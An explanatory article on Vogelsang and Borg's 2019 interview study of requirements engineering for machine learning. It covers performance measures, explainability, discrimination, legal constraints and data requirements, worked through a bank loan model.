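# Vogelsang and Borg's 2019 interview study on requirements engineering for machine learning

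## What did Vogelsang and Borg study, and how?

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning: Perspectives from Data Scientists* is a 2019 workshop paper by two software engineering researchers, Andreas Vogelsang and Markus Borg. It reports interviews with four data scientists, the specialists who prepare data and train machine learning models, about how they find out, write down and check what a model should achieve. Vogelsang and Borg's main claim is that training a system differs so much from coding one that the work of settling requirements has to change. They conclude that requirements engineers need to understand the measures data scientists use to judge a model and fit the peculiarities of machine learning into their own process. Requirements engineers also need to look out for explainability, specific legal requirements and what they call freedom from discrimination, meaning that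 a system draws distinctions only on grounds that society and the law accept.

Vogelsang and Borg both came from automotive software research. Vogelsang was then a junior professor of automotive software engineering at the Technical University of Berlin and headed the software engineering department of a Daimler IT centre, according to the University of Cologne's page *Prof. Dr. Andreas Vogelsang*. Borg worked at RISE, a Swedish state research institute. In an earlier project, Borg, Englund and colleagues had reviewed research on verifying machine learning and surveyed practitioners in safety-critical fields, where a failure can injure or kill (*Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). The difficulties they listed included "specifying expectations on the learning behavior". A Swedish public programme for vehicle research partly funded the interview study.

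The workshop, AIRE (artificial intelligence and requirements engineering), took place on 24 September 2019 on Jeju Island, South Korea, during the yearly IEEE International Requirements Engineering Conference. In their column *Requirements Engineering in the Days of Artificial Intelligence*, Dalpiaz and Niu, two of the workshop's organisers, put attendance at a little over 20. Many of the papers applied artificial intelligence to requirements tasks, such as sorting app reviews into bug reports and feature requests, and Vogelsang co-wrote one of these as well. The interview study was one of a smaller group on what requirements engineering could do for artificial intelligence. The AIRE (2019) programme allowed 20 minutes for a regular talk and ten for discussion. The paper fills seven pages of the proceedings, according to dblp, a computer science bibliography.

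### Requirements when nobody writes the rules

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, analysing, writing down and checking what a system must do and how well. Engineers usually separate requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement states what the system must do, such as estimate how likely a bank's borrower is to default. A quality requirement, also called a non-functional requirement, states what properties the system must have, such as being reliable, or explainable enough that a loan officer can give a rejected applicant the reasons.

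Textbooks commonly divide requirements engineering into four activities, and Vogelsang and Borg organize their advice the same way. The last column of the table lists what the two researchers recommend that requirements engineers do, not what the four interviewees do at work.

| Activity | What it involves | What Vogelsang and Borg add for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Finding out what customers, users and other affected people need | Look for additional data sources; bring in data scientists and legal experts; ask which characteristics of people the model must not use |
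| Analysis | Working out what those needs imply and where they conflict | Discuss performance measures, the preparation of data and the definition of outliers |
| Specification | Writing the requirements down so that others can build and test against them | Set quantitative targets; state requirements on data, explainability, discrimination and law |
| Verification and validation | Checking that the system meets its specification and that it serves the real need | Analyse data from operation, look for bias, detect anomalies and retrain the model |

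Vogelsang and Borg leave out anything common to all software projects, such as understanding business goals, and the question of whether machine learning suits the problem in the first place.

The advice makes sense only if one knows how a model comes to behave as it does. In supervised learning, the most familiar form of machine learning, developers collect training data, which are examples with known right answers. For the bank, these would be past loans, each with a label recording whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm goes through the examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The developers then test the model on examples not used in training and summarize the results in a performance measure, a number that measures how good the predictions are.

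In a conventional project, the bank's experts would have stated a rule for risky loans, a programmer would have coded it, and a tester could have compared the code with the rule. With machine learning, developers can specify the inputs and outputs, choose the examples and decide what level of performance is acceptable, but the rule connecting inputs to outputs comes from training. In *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, a Japanese overview of research on reliable machine learning systems, 石川, 杉山 and colleagues (2019) describe the consequences for engineers. Such a system can always make mistakes. Its behaviour is hard to predict by reasoning and becomes clear only when someone tries it out, and particular outputs are hard to explain. Many applications also concern problems for which no one can clearly define the correct answer.

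In a talk in the same session at Jeju, Mona Rahimi and her colleagues gave the word "pedestrian" as a concrete example. Driver assistance systems depend on the word but, according to Dalpiaz and Niu, specifications seldom define it. A benchmark dataset for pedestrian detection covered pedestrians in wheelchairs poorly. A model trained on it could therefore overlook wheelchair users, even though no engineer had decided to allow this.

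### Why the question was open in 2019

Vogelsang and Borg cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka (2019), *How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems?*, as evidence that requirements engineering is the most difficult activity in developing machine learning systems. The survey ran in Japan in June and July 2018 and drew 278 valid answers. Its organisers sent invitations through a machine learning engineering community, research groups, social media and mailing lists for data scientists, so the respondents were already interested in the subject. Of the respondents, 31% worked in manufacturing, 23% in software companies and 23% in information services. About a third worked in research and development.

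"Most difficult" needs some care, however, because the respondents rated how far existing ways of working still applied to each activity, not how difficult it was. The scale ran from "use the usual methods and tools" to "a fundamentally different way of thinking is necessary". The questionnaire also had no category named requirements engineering. It had one for decisions made with customers about development and operation, alongside others such as training data, architecture, testing and debugging. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, describe customer decision-making and testing as the activities that stood out. Vogelsang and Borg's reading is still fair, since deciding things with customers overlaps heavily with requirements work.

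The same survey is also relevant to the choice of interview topics, because 71% of respondents said convincing and explainable outputs had been important in their projects, far more than named any other quality. Safety had been important for 16.3%, though 26.4% expected it to matter in future projects. Explainability was thus a practical concern among Japanese engineers a year before Vogelsang and Borg argued that it needs explicit requirements.

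In a later and more international survey of 188 practitioners by Kalinowski and colleagues, understanding the problem came out as the most complex phase of a machine learning project. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an earlier paper from the same survey, identified managing customers' expectations as the hardest task in that phase. These findings support the 2019 study's premise that requirements engineering for machine learning is difficult, but they do not test its advice.

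The other prompt came from within requirements research. At the same conference, Horkoff (2019), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, argued that much of what engineers knew about quality requirements no longer applied once a system contained a learned component. Fairness and transparency become prominent, while modularity, the division of code into separable parts, may matter less. Familiar words such as maintainability and usability need new interpretations, and engineers have to re-examine how one quality trades off against another. Horkoff offered a research agenda rather than findings. By Vogelsang and Borg's account it included a proposal to ask machine learning experts how they deal with such qualities, and their interviews do this on a small scale. (Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, later pursued the agenda in industry.)

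### The interviews

The study's three research questions together concerned how machine learning experts elicit, specify and assure requirements and expectations, where assurance means gaining grounds for confidence that the system meets them. Including expectations matters because data scientists seldom receive a requirements document, and many would not use the word "requirement" for what a customer hopes a model will do.

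Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four people, identified only as P1 to P4. P1 and P2 worked in research, P3 in the mobility sector and P4 in finance. Vogelsang conducted all the interviews, which lasted about an hour each. They were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepares questions but may change their order, follow up on interesting answers or let the conversation move to unforeseen topics. This format suits a subject on which nobody yet knows the right questions, but because the four conversations differed somewhat, the answers are harder to compare than responses to a single questionnaire.

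Students helped to transcribe the recordings. Vogelsang and Borg then used thematic coding, a standard method of analysing interviews in which researchers label passages of the transcript and group related labels into themes. Both took part in the coding and cross-checked it. They also translated the quotations in the paper. The translation matters little where interviewees describe what they do at work, but it matters more where an argument depends on a single term.

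Readers can fairly easily tell the interviewees' views from Vogelsang and Borg's. Interviewees' statements are labeled by speaker and often quoted directly, while Vogelsang and Borg tend to introduce their own inferences with "we conclude". The distinction matters because they do not always agree with the interviewees. For example, P3 thought it useless to specify requirements on the data itself, but Vogelsang and Borg recommend that requirements engineers do so.

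### What four interviews can support

Four interviews are few even for a study of this kind. At about the same time, Wan, Xia and colleagues studied a broader question in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, using 14 interviews and a survey of 342 people in 26 countries. With that design, researchers can learn about a problem in an interview and then use the survey to find out how many others have it. Vogelsang and Borg could do only the first part. P3, for example, described a project that failed because people had entered false data to satisfy an incentive scheme. It is useful for a requirements engineer to know that such failures occur, but the interviews cannot show how often they occur or whether they matter more than problems that none of the four mentioned.

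The backgrounds of the four interviewees matter as much as their number. Two worked in research, where contracts, paying customers and regulators may have less influence than elsewhere. P4 reported having to use at least five years of data when predicting loan losses, a kind of constraint that a university scientist may never face. Only one person came from finance and one from mobility, so readers cannot tell whether their answers are typical of the industry or only of the individual.

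The larger gap is that Vogelsang and Borg interviewed no requirements engineers or customers. Several of their conclusions are about these people, including that customers do not understand measures such as precision and recall well, and that projects need a requirements engineer to translate between customer and data scientist. The first conclusion is what data scientists think of their customers. It may well be right, but customers might have described the same conversations differently, perhaps saying that no one asked them what the consequences of a mistake would be. The second is an inference by Vogelsang and Borg, whose own field is requirements engineering. The interviews do not rule out another solution, which is for data scientists to learn to ask better questions. Even a small study can include both sides. In February 2019, the Japanese group, 石川 and colleagues, interviewed four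 companies, two that built machine learning systems for others and two that commissioned and used them.

The absence of requirements engineers also slightly weakens the central claim that requirements work changes with machine learning. People who have done this work on projects with and without machine learning are best placed to compare the two, but Vogelsang and Borg make the comparison themselves, from their knowledge of the field. This is probably enough to support the broad point, since the difference between coding a rule and training a model is plain without interviews, but it is weak evidence for the finer claims about which activities change and by how much.

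In their section on threats to validity, Vogelsang and Borg do not discuss whether findings from this sample generalise. Their cross-checking guards against one researcher misreading a transcript, but not against bias in the choice of interviewees. Elsewhere, they modestly call the work a first step towards a method for requirements engineering in machine learning. Four interviews are enough for that if the study is read as a list of matters that a requirements engineer should raise, illustrated with reports from practice.

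Vogelsang and Borg did not recruit anyone for experience of safety-critical work, and they name engineers of such systems among the people they still meant to interview. Safety is the topic on which readers can most easily overestimate what the paper covers. Vogelsang and Borg's background might lead readers to expect interviews about driving systems. Dalpiaz and Niu also add their own emphasis on safety when they summarise the paper's point about legal requirements, saying that it particularly concerns rules for artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings.

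## How should a machine learning system's performance and other qualities be specified?

A data scientist cannot do much with a customer's request for a model that finds errors in a database until someone specifies how many errors the model must find and how many false alarms are tolerable. P3, the interviewee from the mobility sector, told Vogelsang and Borg that a successful project needs clear requirements and, above all, a specified evaluation measure. P3 also considered predictive power (how good a model's predictions are) a functional requirement.

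This classification is unusual, since most engineers would call "estimate the risk of default" the function and the accuracy of the estimate a quality. Vogelsang and Borg defend P3's view on practical grounds, because a model becomes useful only once its performance passes some threshold. For example, a loan model that does no better than guessing has not delivered its function.

Habibullah and Horkoff later interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in industry, two of whom identified as data scientists. Eight instead classed accuracy or correctness as an important non-functional requirement, more than named any other quality. International standards don't settle whether correctness is a functional requirement. In ISO/IEC 25010, a general model of software quality, ISO (2023) lists "functional correctness" under functional suitability, but the whole model is a list of qualities.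 In a draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a companion standard for AI systems, ISO (2022) added that developers should expect a certain error rate and so must measure correctness and incorrectness carefully. People have to agree on a number under either label. The label matters mainly in negotiation, because teams routinely trade one quality against another but seldom accept a missing function.

P3 complained that customers do not understand the measures behind such numbers. P1, a researcher, thought data scientists needed domain knowledge, statistics and computer science to help a client set reasonable targets. Vogelsang and Borg conclude that requirements engineers will need these skills too. Three of Habibullah and Horkoff's ten interviewees likewise said that clients were unaware of quality requirements. *Understanding and Managing Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah,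 2023) reports a follow-up survey in which 20 respondents (77%) agreed that customers' lack of awareness was a challenge, and 16 (62%) agreed that engineers lacked awareness too. The claims about customers again come from practitioners, and being unaware of quality requirements is a broader problem than misreading a precision figure.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

The common measures all come from four counts. Positive cases are those the model should find, and all others are negative. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is a negative case that the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is one it does not flag.

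- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that the model gets right
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly positive cases that the model flags
- Lift = precision / base rate, where the base rate is the share of positive cases in the whole population

P1 used a dataset in which 10% of the entries are errors to show how accuracy can mislead. Suppose it has 1,000 records, 100 of them wrong, and a classifier that never reports an error. It gets the 900 good records right and so has an accuracy of 90%, but its recall is 0 out of 100. (Its precision has no value, since it flags nothing.)

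P1 thought recall was a better measure here, and this classifier does score poorly on it. But a useless model can just as easily score well on recall alone. A classifier that flags all 1,000 records has a recall of 100% and a precision of only 10%.

A specification therefore has to address both kinds of mistake, and Vogelsang and Borg advise requirements engineers to ask whether false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Plain accuracy weights them equally. If a missed error is instead ten times as bad as a needless check, the classifier that flags nothing gets a penalty of 1,000 units on these records, and the one that flags everything gets 900. Vogelsang and Borg also cite advice from Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, to judge a project by a single number so that progress is easier to measure. A weighted penalty like this one would work, but the customer has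 to supply the weights.

### P3's case for lift

P3 preferred a less common measure, lift, which is precision divided by the base rate, reasoning that most people do not realise that precision depends on the base rate. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15% of a population, a model that finds them with a precision of 60% has a lift of 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. Picking people at random would be right only 15% of the time, but a customer who hears "60%" might think the model is barely better than tossing a coin.

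Lift depends on it too. Take a model with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, which means that it wrongly flags a tenth of the negative cases. For a base rate *b*:

precision = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

lift = 0.8 / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

The table applies this one model to 10,000 people at three base rates.

| Base rate | Positives found | False alarms | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
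|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 15% | 1,200 | 850 | 59% | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 1.5% | 120 | 985 | 11% | 7.2 | 66.7 |

When the base rate falls from 15% to 1.5%, lift nearly doubles while precision drops to 11%. A customer who saw only the lift would think the model had improved, although almost nine in ten of its alarms are now false. Lift also has a maximum, because precision cannot exceed 100%. A lift target of 4 is impossible to meet when more than a quarter of the population is positive, but easy when positives are rare, since at a base rate of 1.5% it requires a precision of only 6%.

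It is safer to specify recall and the false positive rate, and to state the base rate expected in use. The first two stay about the same when the base rate changes, as long as the positive and negative cases themselves stay similar, and anyone can calculate precision and lift from the three figures. Lift is still a good way to explain a result to a customer if the base rate is given with it. Vogelsang and Borg similarly advise requirements engineers to explain what a given precision means for the distribution of the data.

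### Expected and desired performance

A performance target also has to specify when and on what data it will be measured. Vogelsang and Borg distinguish expected performance, which the team can check as soon as training ends, from desired performance, which it can assess only once the system is in operation. The weaker word "desired" reflects how little a team can promise. They quote Ishikawa and Yoshioka, who say it is impossible to estimate or assure in advance what accuracy a project can achieve.

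The distinction is useful, but it should be reworded. Vogelsang and Borg define expected performance as performance "on the training data". Taken literally, that target is nearly worthless, because a model can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. A table that stored every past loan with its outcome would score 100% on that data. Developers therefore test a model on held-out data, the examples not used in training. One of Habibullah and Horkoff's interviewees also warned that overfitting makes measurements invalid. Vogelsang and Borg may have meant all the data available during development, but a requirements engineer should not copy their phrase into a contract.

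Testing on held-out data can miss failures that occur in operation. P3 described a project in which staff had entered false data to satisfy an incentive scheme. Held-out records from the same staff would have contained the same falsehoods, so the model would have passed. A trial before release can catch some of these failures. One of Habibullah and Horkoff's interviewees, who worked in medicine, suggested comparing doctors' judgements with and without the machine and testing whether the difference is statistically significant.

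Performance can also decline after release as real-world data diverges from the training data. *An integration engineering framework for machine learning in healthcare* lists accounting for predictable degradation in requirements as one of the challenges of machine learning. Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees agreed that teams need to monitor a running system and retrain it regularly, and Vogelsang and Borg want the requirements engineer to specify when and how often. A senior data scientist interviewed by Habibullah and Horkoff considered "retrainability" a new kind of quality requirement, covering when and how to retrain and with which data. Habibullah and his colleagues found no papers on it in a search of the Scopus database that ran to September 2021.

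A team can make a performance target firmer by specifying the minimum for operation, how it will learn the right answers, and what happens when performance falls below the minimum. Learning the right answers is often the hard part. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. While it waits, it can only watch for warning signs, such as a shift in applicants' incomes.

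### Explainability

P3 distinguished between explaining the model, meaning what it has learned overall, and explaining a single prediction. In the bank, a risk manager might want to know how income and existing debt affect scores across all applicants, while a rejected applicant wants to know what counted against their application. An explanation that satisfies the risk manager may be useless to the applicant, so a requirement for "an explainable model" is too vague.

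Making a model explainable can also reduce its predictive power. P4, who worked in finance, said that the team often used only models that show how inputs relate to outputs. These made weaker predictions, but customers usually preferred them. P1 similarly chose the model with fewer features (input variables, such as age or income) when it performed about as well. P4's customers were willing to give up some predictive power, which is in tension with P3's view of it as a functional requirement. A specification could accommodate both views by setting a minimum level of performance and letting the customer give up anything above it for a clearer model. P4 gave no figures for the loss. Finance is also heavily regulated, so customers in other industries may choose differently.

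Vogelsang and Borg observe that machine learning researchers focus on how to produce explanations and neglect when they are needed. They want requirements engineers to ask users which situations and decisions the system must explain, and to write these down.

Later studies suggest that this is difficult in practice. Habibullah and Horkoff found that explainability was among the qualities practitioners had trouble measuring. *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, an interview study with 14 practitioners from 11 companies, found that they frequently used SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. But they often had difficulty communicating with non-technical people and lacked a standard approach.

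In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck work on explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver assistance feature they already knew. The practitioners thought aloud as they used three established techniques at each of three steps, including interviews and brainstorming for elicitation, structured sentences and diagrams for specification, and walkthroughs and legal compliance checks for validation.

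The first problem was that participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was. When brainstorming, they drifted towards more familiar and measurable topics such as performance and safety. When they wrote requirements, explainability overlapped with transparency, fairness and accountability, and they were unsure how to make it testable. By the validation step, they often discussed whether a requirement was clearly worded, and much less often whether an explanation would help anyone understand or decide.

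Habiba and colleagues call these results preliminary. All eight participants came from one company, only one had advanced experience of requirements engineering, and none had advanced experience of AI. The researchers also didn't ask them to specify any other quality for comparison, so some of the difficulty may apply to quality requirements in general. Still, the study shows a gap in the 2019 advice. A tester can't judge from a list of situations that need explaining whether an explanation is good enough. For the bank, a testable requirement might be that, in a stated share of trial cases, loan officers who read the explanation can name a change that would have reversed the decision.

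### Freedom from discrimination

A classifier always discriminates in the sense that it distinguishes between cases, so Vogelsang and Borg ask only that it do so on grounds that society and the law accept. Which grounds are acceptable depends on the use. Vogelsang and Borg name race and gender as illegal grounds in systems for insurance policies or for filtering job candidates, but P1 pointed out that both may be essential in a system that supports medical decisions. A requirements engineer therefore has to ask which features are forbidden in each application.

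Vogelsang and Borg consider discrimination a more serious problem in machine learning than in conventional programs, partly because no one can point to an offending line of code, such as one that raises a woman's insurance premium. Training can also amplify a pattern in the data. In an example they take from earlier research, a word that appears in 60% of training sentences might appear in 70% of a model's predictions.

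Vogelsang and Borg propose two ways for data scientists to address discrimination. They can remove protected characteristics from the training data, or they can identify the features that matter most in the trained model so that the requirements engineer can judge whether any of them suggests unacceptable discrimination. One interviewee, P1, described the second approach as ranking features by how much information they contribute and checking whether religion decides who gets a job.

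Removing a feature is not enough, because other features can stand in for it. Suppose a bank deletes religion from its records but keeps postcodes. If members of one faith live mostly in a few districts and loan officers used to reject them unfairly, a model trained on those past decisions can learn to reject applicants from those districts. P1's check would also miss the problem, because the ranking of features would show postcode instead of religion, and postcode looks harmless to anyone who does not know the town. To find the problem, the bank would have to compare results between religious groups, which requires knowing applicants' religion, at least in a test set. P2 similarly remarked that tools can balance discrimination only if one knows in advance which attributes to balance.

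The 2019 definition covers what a decision is based on and sets no target for its results. A team could set one using the measures above, such as by requiring that recall differ between groups by no more than a few percentage points. It would have to choose the measure carefully. If two groups have base rates of 15% and 1.5%, the model in the table has the same recall and false positive rate for both, but 59% of its flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. Unless a model is nearly perfect, it cannot equalise all three measures when base rates differ this much, and the choice between them depends on the customer, the law and the people affected.

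Teams show little sign of settling such questions early. Only two of Habibullah and Horkoff's ten interviewees named fairness as an important quality, though three mentioned bias. The researchers list fairness among the qualities difficult to measure. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), a review of material published outside academic journals, found that practitioners manage fairness mainly through representative data, corrections during training and continuous monitoring. Requirements and governance at the start of a project received less attention.

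### Fairness in the ISO/IEC standards

Vogelsang and Borg called freedom from discrimination a new quality requirement because established standards, such as the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, did not include it. Engineers use these standards as checklists, so a quality missing from them is easy to forget. The month before the Jeju workshop, *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) identified the same gap. It proposed adding "mitigation of risk by unfair bias" to the standard's model of quality in use, which covers the effects of a system when people use it.

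The 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 25010 partly closes this gap. It has nine main characteristics, including a new one for safety but none for fairness. The nearest entry is inclusivity, which ISO defines as the capability of a product "to be utilised by people of various backgrounds". This definition covers only users, and a loan applicant whom a model rejects may never use the system.

ISO (2023) published the first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, its quality model for AI systems. The model lists societal and ethical risk mitigation under quality in use. In the 2022 ISO draft, a note to that entry names fairness in a long list that also includes privacy, accountability and labour practices. The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps the note and adds environmental sustainability to the product qualities, but still has no separate entry for fairness. It went to a vote between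 December 2025 and March 2026, and according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a final draft is due to replace the 2023 edition. Engineers who use the standard will therefore find fairness mentioned, but will have to look elsewhere for a measure or a target.

### Legal requirements

All four interviewees raised legal or ethical difficulties. P3 described a problem with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which P3 understood to require that a team know what its model will deliver before developing it. A data scientist may expect to need about 20 of 100 available features without knowing which 20, and so has to ask people for consent to use all 100. The legal department then objects that collecting the 80 unused features is illegal.

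P3 was describing one company's experience, and the GDPR permits more than that account suggests. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A team might also be able to explore all 100 features with a small group of volunteers, then collect only the useful ones from everybody else. A lawyer would have to judge whether that is acceptable in a given case, which supports Vogelsang and Borg's advice to involve legal experts during elicitation. Still, exploring data does conflict with collecting no more than necessary. This conflict also affects the fairness test above, because a bank that records applicants' religion to check for discrimination is holding sensitive data.

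P2 pointed out that people may withdraw consent to the use of their data. Deleting a person's record from a database is simple, but training has already used it to adjust numbers throughout the model, and P2 knew of no easy way to remove its influence short of retraining the entire model. P2 did not say when the law requires retraining. If a project retrains on a schedule anyway, the specification can require the team to drop withdrawn records before each round and can set the longest acceptable delay. The team would need to know which records went into which model. Vogelsang and Borg ask for a similar trail, called data lineage, to show that no illegal feature influenced the final training data.

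For P4, the law applied to the development work itself, which had to follow a predefined process before financial regulators would accept the result. Regulation was less prominent in Habibullah and Horkoff's interviews, where one person in ten named it as a difficulty, but they asked about software qualities and not directly about law. At Daimler Truck, compliance checking was the only technique that led participants to discuss regulation. They struggled to interpret abstract legal terms and to reconcile openness about the system with confidentiality. Habiba and colleagues attribute these difficulties partly to the absence of legal experts from the sessions.

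## What can be required of training data, and who should specify it?

Vogelsang and Borg propose that data requirements, which state what a model's training or test data must contain or be like, may form a new class of requirement. The idea follows from the fact that a model learns its behaviour from data. P2, one of the two researchers interviewed, thought it was a misconception to talk about "the algorithm" doing this or that, because one always has to consider the data as well. Two banks could train models with identical code on different loan records and end up accepting different applicants.

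Vogelsang and Borg build on an analogy from Breck and colleagues, who had published a checklist for testing machine learning systems. In conventional software, a compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Breck and colleagues compare training to compilation, with the code and the training data together as the source, and infer that data needs testing just as code does. Vogelsang and Borg add that training data also needs requirements that someone specifies and validates.

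The analogy between training data and code has limits. A programmer can write code to meet a requirement, but nobody can write new loan records to order, because they come from what borrowers did. A tester can often find the line of code behind a fault, while developers can seldom identify the record that caused a bad prediction. Data requirements therefore mostly govern which data a team collects, accepts and rejects.

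Data requirements are not entirely new. ISO/IEC 25012, a standard on data quality, dates from 2008, though Vogelsang and Borg observe that requirements engineers use it less than the related standard on software quality. Later work is more specific about what to require. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists sources, access rights, volume, format, meaning, freshness, retention and quality thresholds, and treats each as something a team can test.

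### Quantity

Vogelsang and Borg argue that requirements on data quantity should specify how diverse the examples must be instead of how many there are. People commonly ask for more data when a model performs poorly, but more of the same may not help. Vogelsang and Borg rely on the interviewee P2, who said that a model can learn a lot about a disease with many cases in the data but nothing useful from a single case. P2 added that outliers are more likely to become classes of their own in more diverse data.

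P2's example is partly about quantity, though, because the rare disease needs more cases. A usable requirement would set a minimum number of cases for each group that matters. Suppose a bank has 100,000 past loans, but its test data contains only 10 defaults by self-employed borrowers. Missing one more of those defaults lowers the measured recall for that group by ten percentage points, and adding salaried borrowers doesn't make the estimate more reliable. Minimum counts also matter for fairness, because P3 blamed unrepresentative training data for a large part of the discrimination in machine learning.

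Generating artificial examples only sometimes gets round the problem. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. One explained that examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows without covering the boundary between classes. Another used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases. The usefulness of artificial examples probably depends on whether the person generating them knows something that the sample doesn't contain.

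In P4's case, models of loan losses had to use at least five years of data. According to a question-and-answer page of the European Banking Authority (EBA), European banking rules set the same minimum for banks that use their own risk models, and also require their estimates of default to reflect current lending standards. These two requirements can conflict. If a bank tightened its standards two years ago, the first three of its five years of data include borrowers it would now turn away. The EBA suggests adjusting the estimates or adding a safety margin, so a data requirement for the loan model needs to specify how to treat older records as well as how many years to cover.

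### Quality

P1 considered completeness, consistency and correctness the most important dimensions of data quality. Vogelsang and Borg explain that completeness means the data covers the whole range of possible values, such as borrowers of every age. Consistency means the format is the same throughout, so that no branch records monthly income while the others record yearly income. Correctness is how far one can rely on the data being true.

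A script can check the first two fairly well, but checking correctness requires evidence from outside the dataset. Vogelsang and Borg say correctness depends strongly on how people collected the data, so they ask requirements engineers to examine provenance, the record of where data came from. P1 trusted public datasets less because nobody is paid to maintain them. One of Gopinath and colleagues' interviewees went further, saying that "any data without lineage is not trustable".

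Labels are a separate source of error. P2 was almost certain that data labelled by humans is biased. Because checking every label by hand takes too long, an engineer in the 2026 interviews trained a model on the labels and re-examined the examples on which its error was unusually high. This finds individual mistakes but can't find a bias that all the labellers share, because the model has learned it too. A requirement on labels should therefore include a written definition and a check of some labels by people who did not produce them.

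### False data in P3's projects

P3 described cases of false data in which the client organisation used the same data to train a model and to monitor the staff who reported it, so they entered whatever the incentive system rewarded. The model seemed to perform well during development, but its results were useless in deployment.

The paper gives no further details, but an invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose repair technicians record how long each job takes and earn a bonus for finishing within an hour, so they record many two-hour jobs as 55 minutes. A model trained on these records learns to predict 55 minutes for such jobs, and testing doesn't reveal the error because the test records contain the same false times. Checks for completeness and consistency don't reveal it either.

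Two requirements on data collection could have caught the problem. The first is that nobody may use the entries to assess or reward the people who make them. This follows from P3's remark that using training data for other purposes is a common mistake. It works only if the team sets it before collection begins, and a client may not want to give up the bonus scheme. The second is that someone must compare a random sample of entries with independent evidence, such as the location logs of the technicians' vans. If 5% of entries are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including a false one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If 30% are false, a sample of ten has a 97% chance.

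Gopinath and colleagues found a related problem in which organisations reuse old data for AI without having defined its quality for that purpose. One participant said the data "was not created for how we use it". A requirement to list every past and present use of a dataset would help in both situations.

### P3's objection to data requirements

P3 nevertheless rejected the idea that data scientists can specify requirements on the data itself: "You could try, but it won't help." Vogelsang and Borg take this to mean that data scientists have to make the most of the data they have. They then conclude that specifying the collection, formats and ranges of data is an important part of a requirements engineer's work, but they don't discuss P3's disagreement.

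The two positions are largely compatible if P3 meant data that already exists. A specification cannot change what a bank recorded ten years ago, but it can set which sources the bank uses from now on and how staff should record income. P3's warning about using training data for other purposes is close to a requirement on collection. P3 was also speaking about data scientists, who may receive data only after a customer has collected it, and the customer may have more control.

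Some disagreement remains, because Vogelsang and Borg also want the specification to state how much data is needed and how good it must be, even for existing datasets. Such a requirement can help even when nobody can change the data, since a team can reject a dataset or restrict what it uses the model for. Hassine (2025), in *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, offers a way to model this decision, with requirements that a dataset must meet before use and a way for requirements engineers to compare alternatives. For example, a bank with almost no records of borrowers under 25 can use a data requirement to rule out applying the model to that group.

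P3's objection is strongest when the missing data can't be collected. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe vehicle crashes destroy the hardware that records crash data. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which the product owner said accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. The team couldn't meet a requirement for those records, but writing it down could at least show them which crashes their data leaves out.

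### The four activities, applied to a loan model

The bank's loan model illustrates Vogelsang and Borg's table of changes to requirements work. During elicitation, the requirements engineer looks for data beyond the bank's own records. P1 once added outside data to a small dataset and found that it explained phenomena in the original. Vogelsang and Borg suggest asking stakeholders for hypotheses, because these can point to sources. If a loan officer suspects that seasonal workers miss payments in winter, the team has a reason to look for employment histories. A data scientist can then judge which sources are likely to be useful, and a lawyer can judge which ones the bank may legally use.

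During analysis, the team decides how to prepare the data, including whether a yearly income of €2 million is a typing error or a rich applicant, and whether a borrower who missed three payments and later repaid in full counts as having defaulted. Vogelsang and Borg warn that a data scientist may make such decisions simply because they improve the model. If the loans that are hardest to predict are dropped as outliers, accuracy rises on the rest, but similar people will still apply. P2 described preparation as a complex series of steps that a data scientist "tinkers" together, and said this becomes a problem when something stops working. The team therefore needs a written list of the steps from raw records to final dataset.

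*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) reproduces an earlier framework's template for specifying requirements. Each requirement has an identifier, a description, one of four types and the evidence to collect. The table illustrates the types with invented requirements for the loan model.

| Type | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Staff who earn commission on a loan do not enter the applicant's income | Payslips for a random sample of applicants |
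| Representativeness | The data covers five years and includes at least 200 defaults by self-employed borrowers | Counts by year and type of employment |
| Preparation | The team removes a loan as an outlier only under a written rule | A log of removed loans, with reasons |
| Annotation | "Default" means a payment more than 90 days late | A second person's labels for 200 loans |

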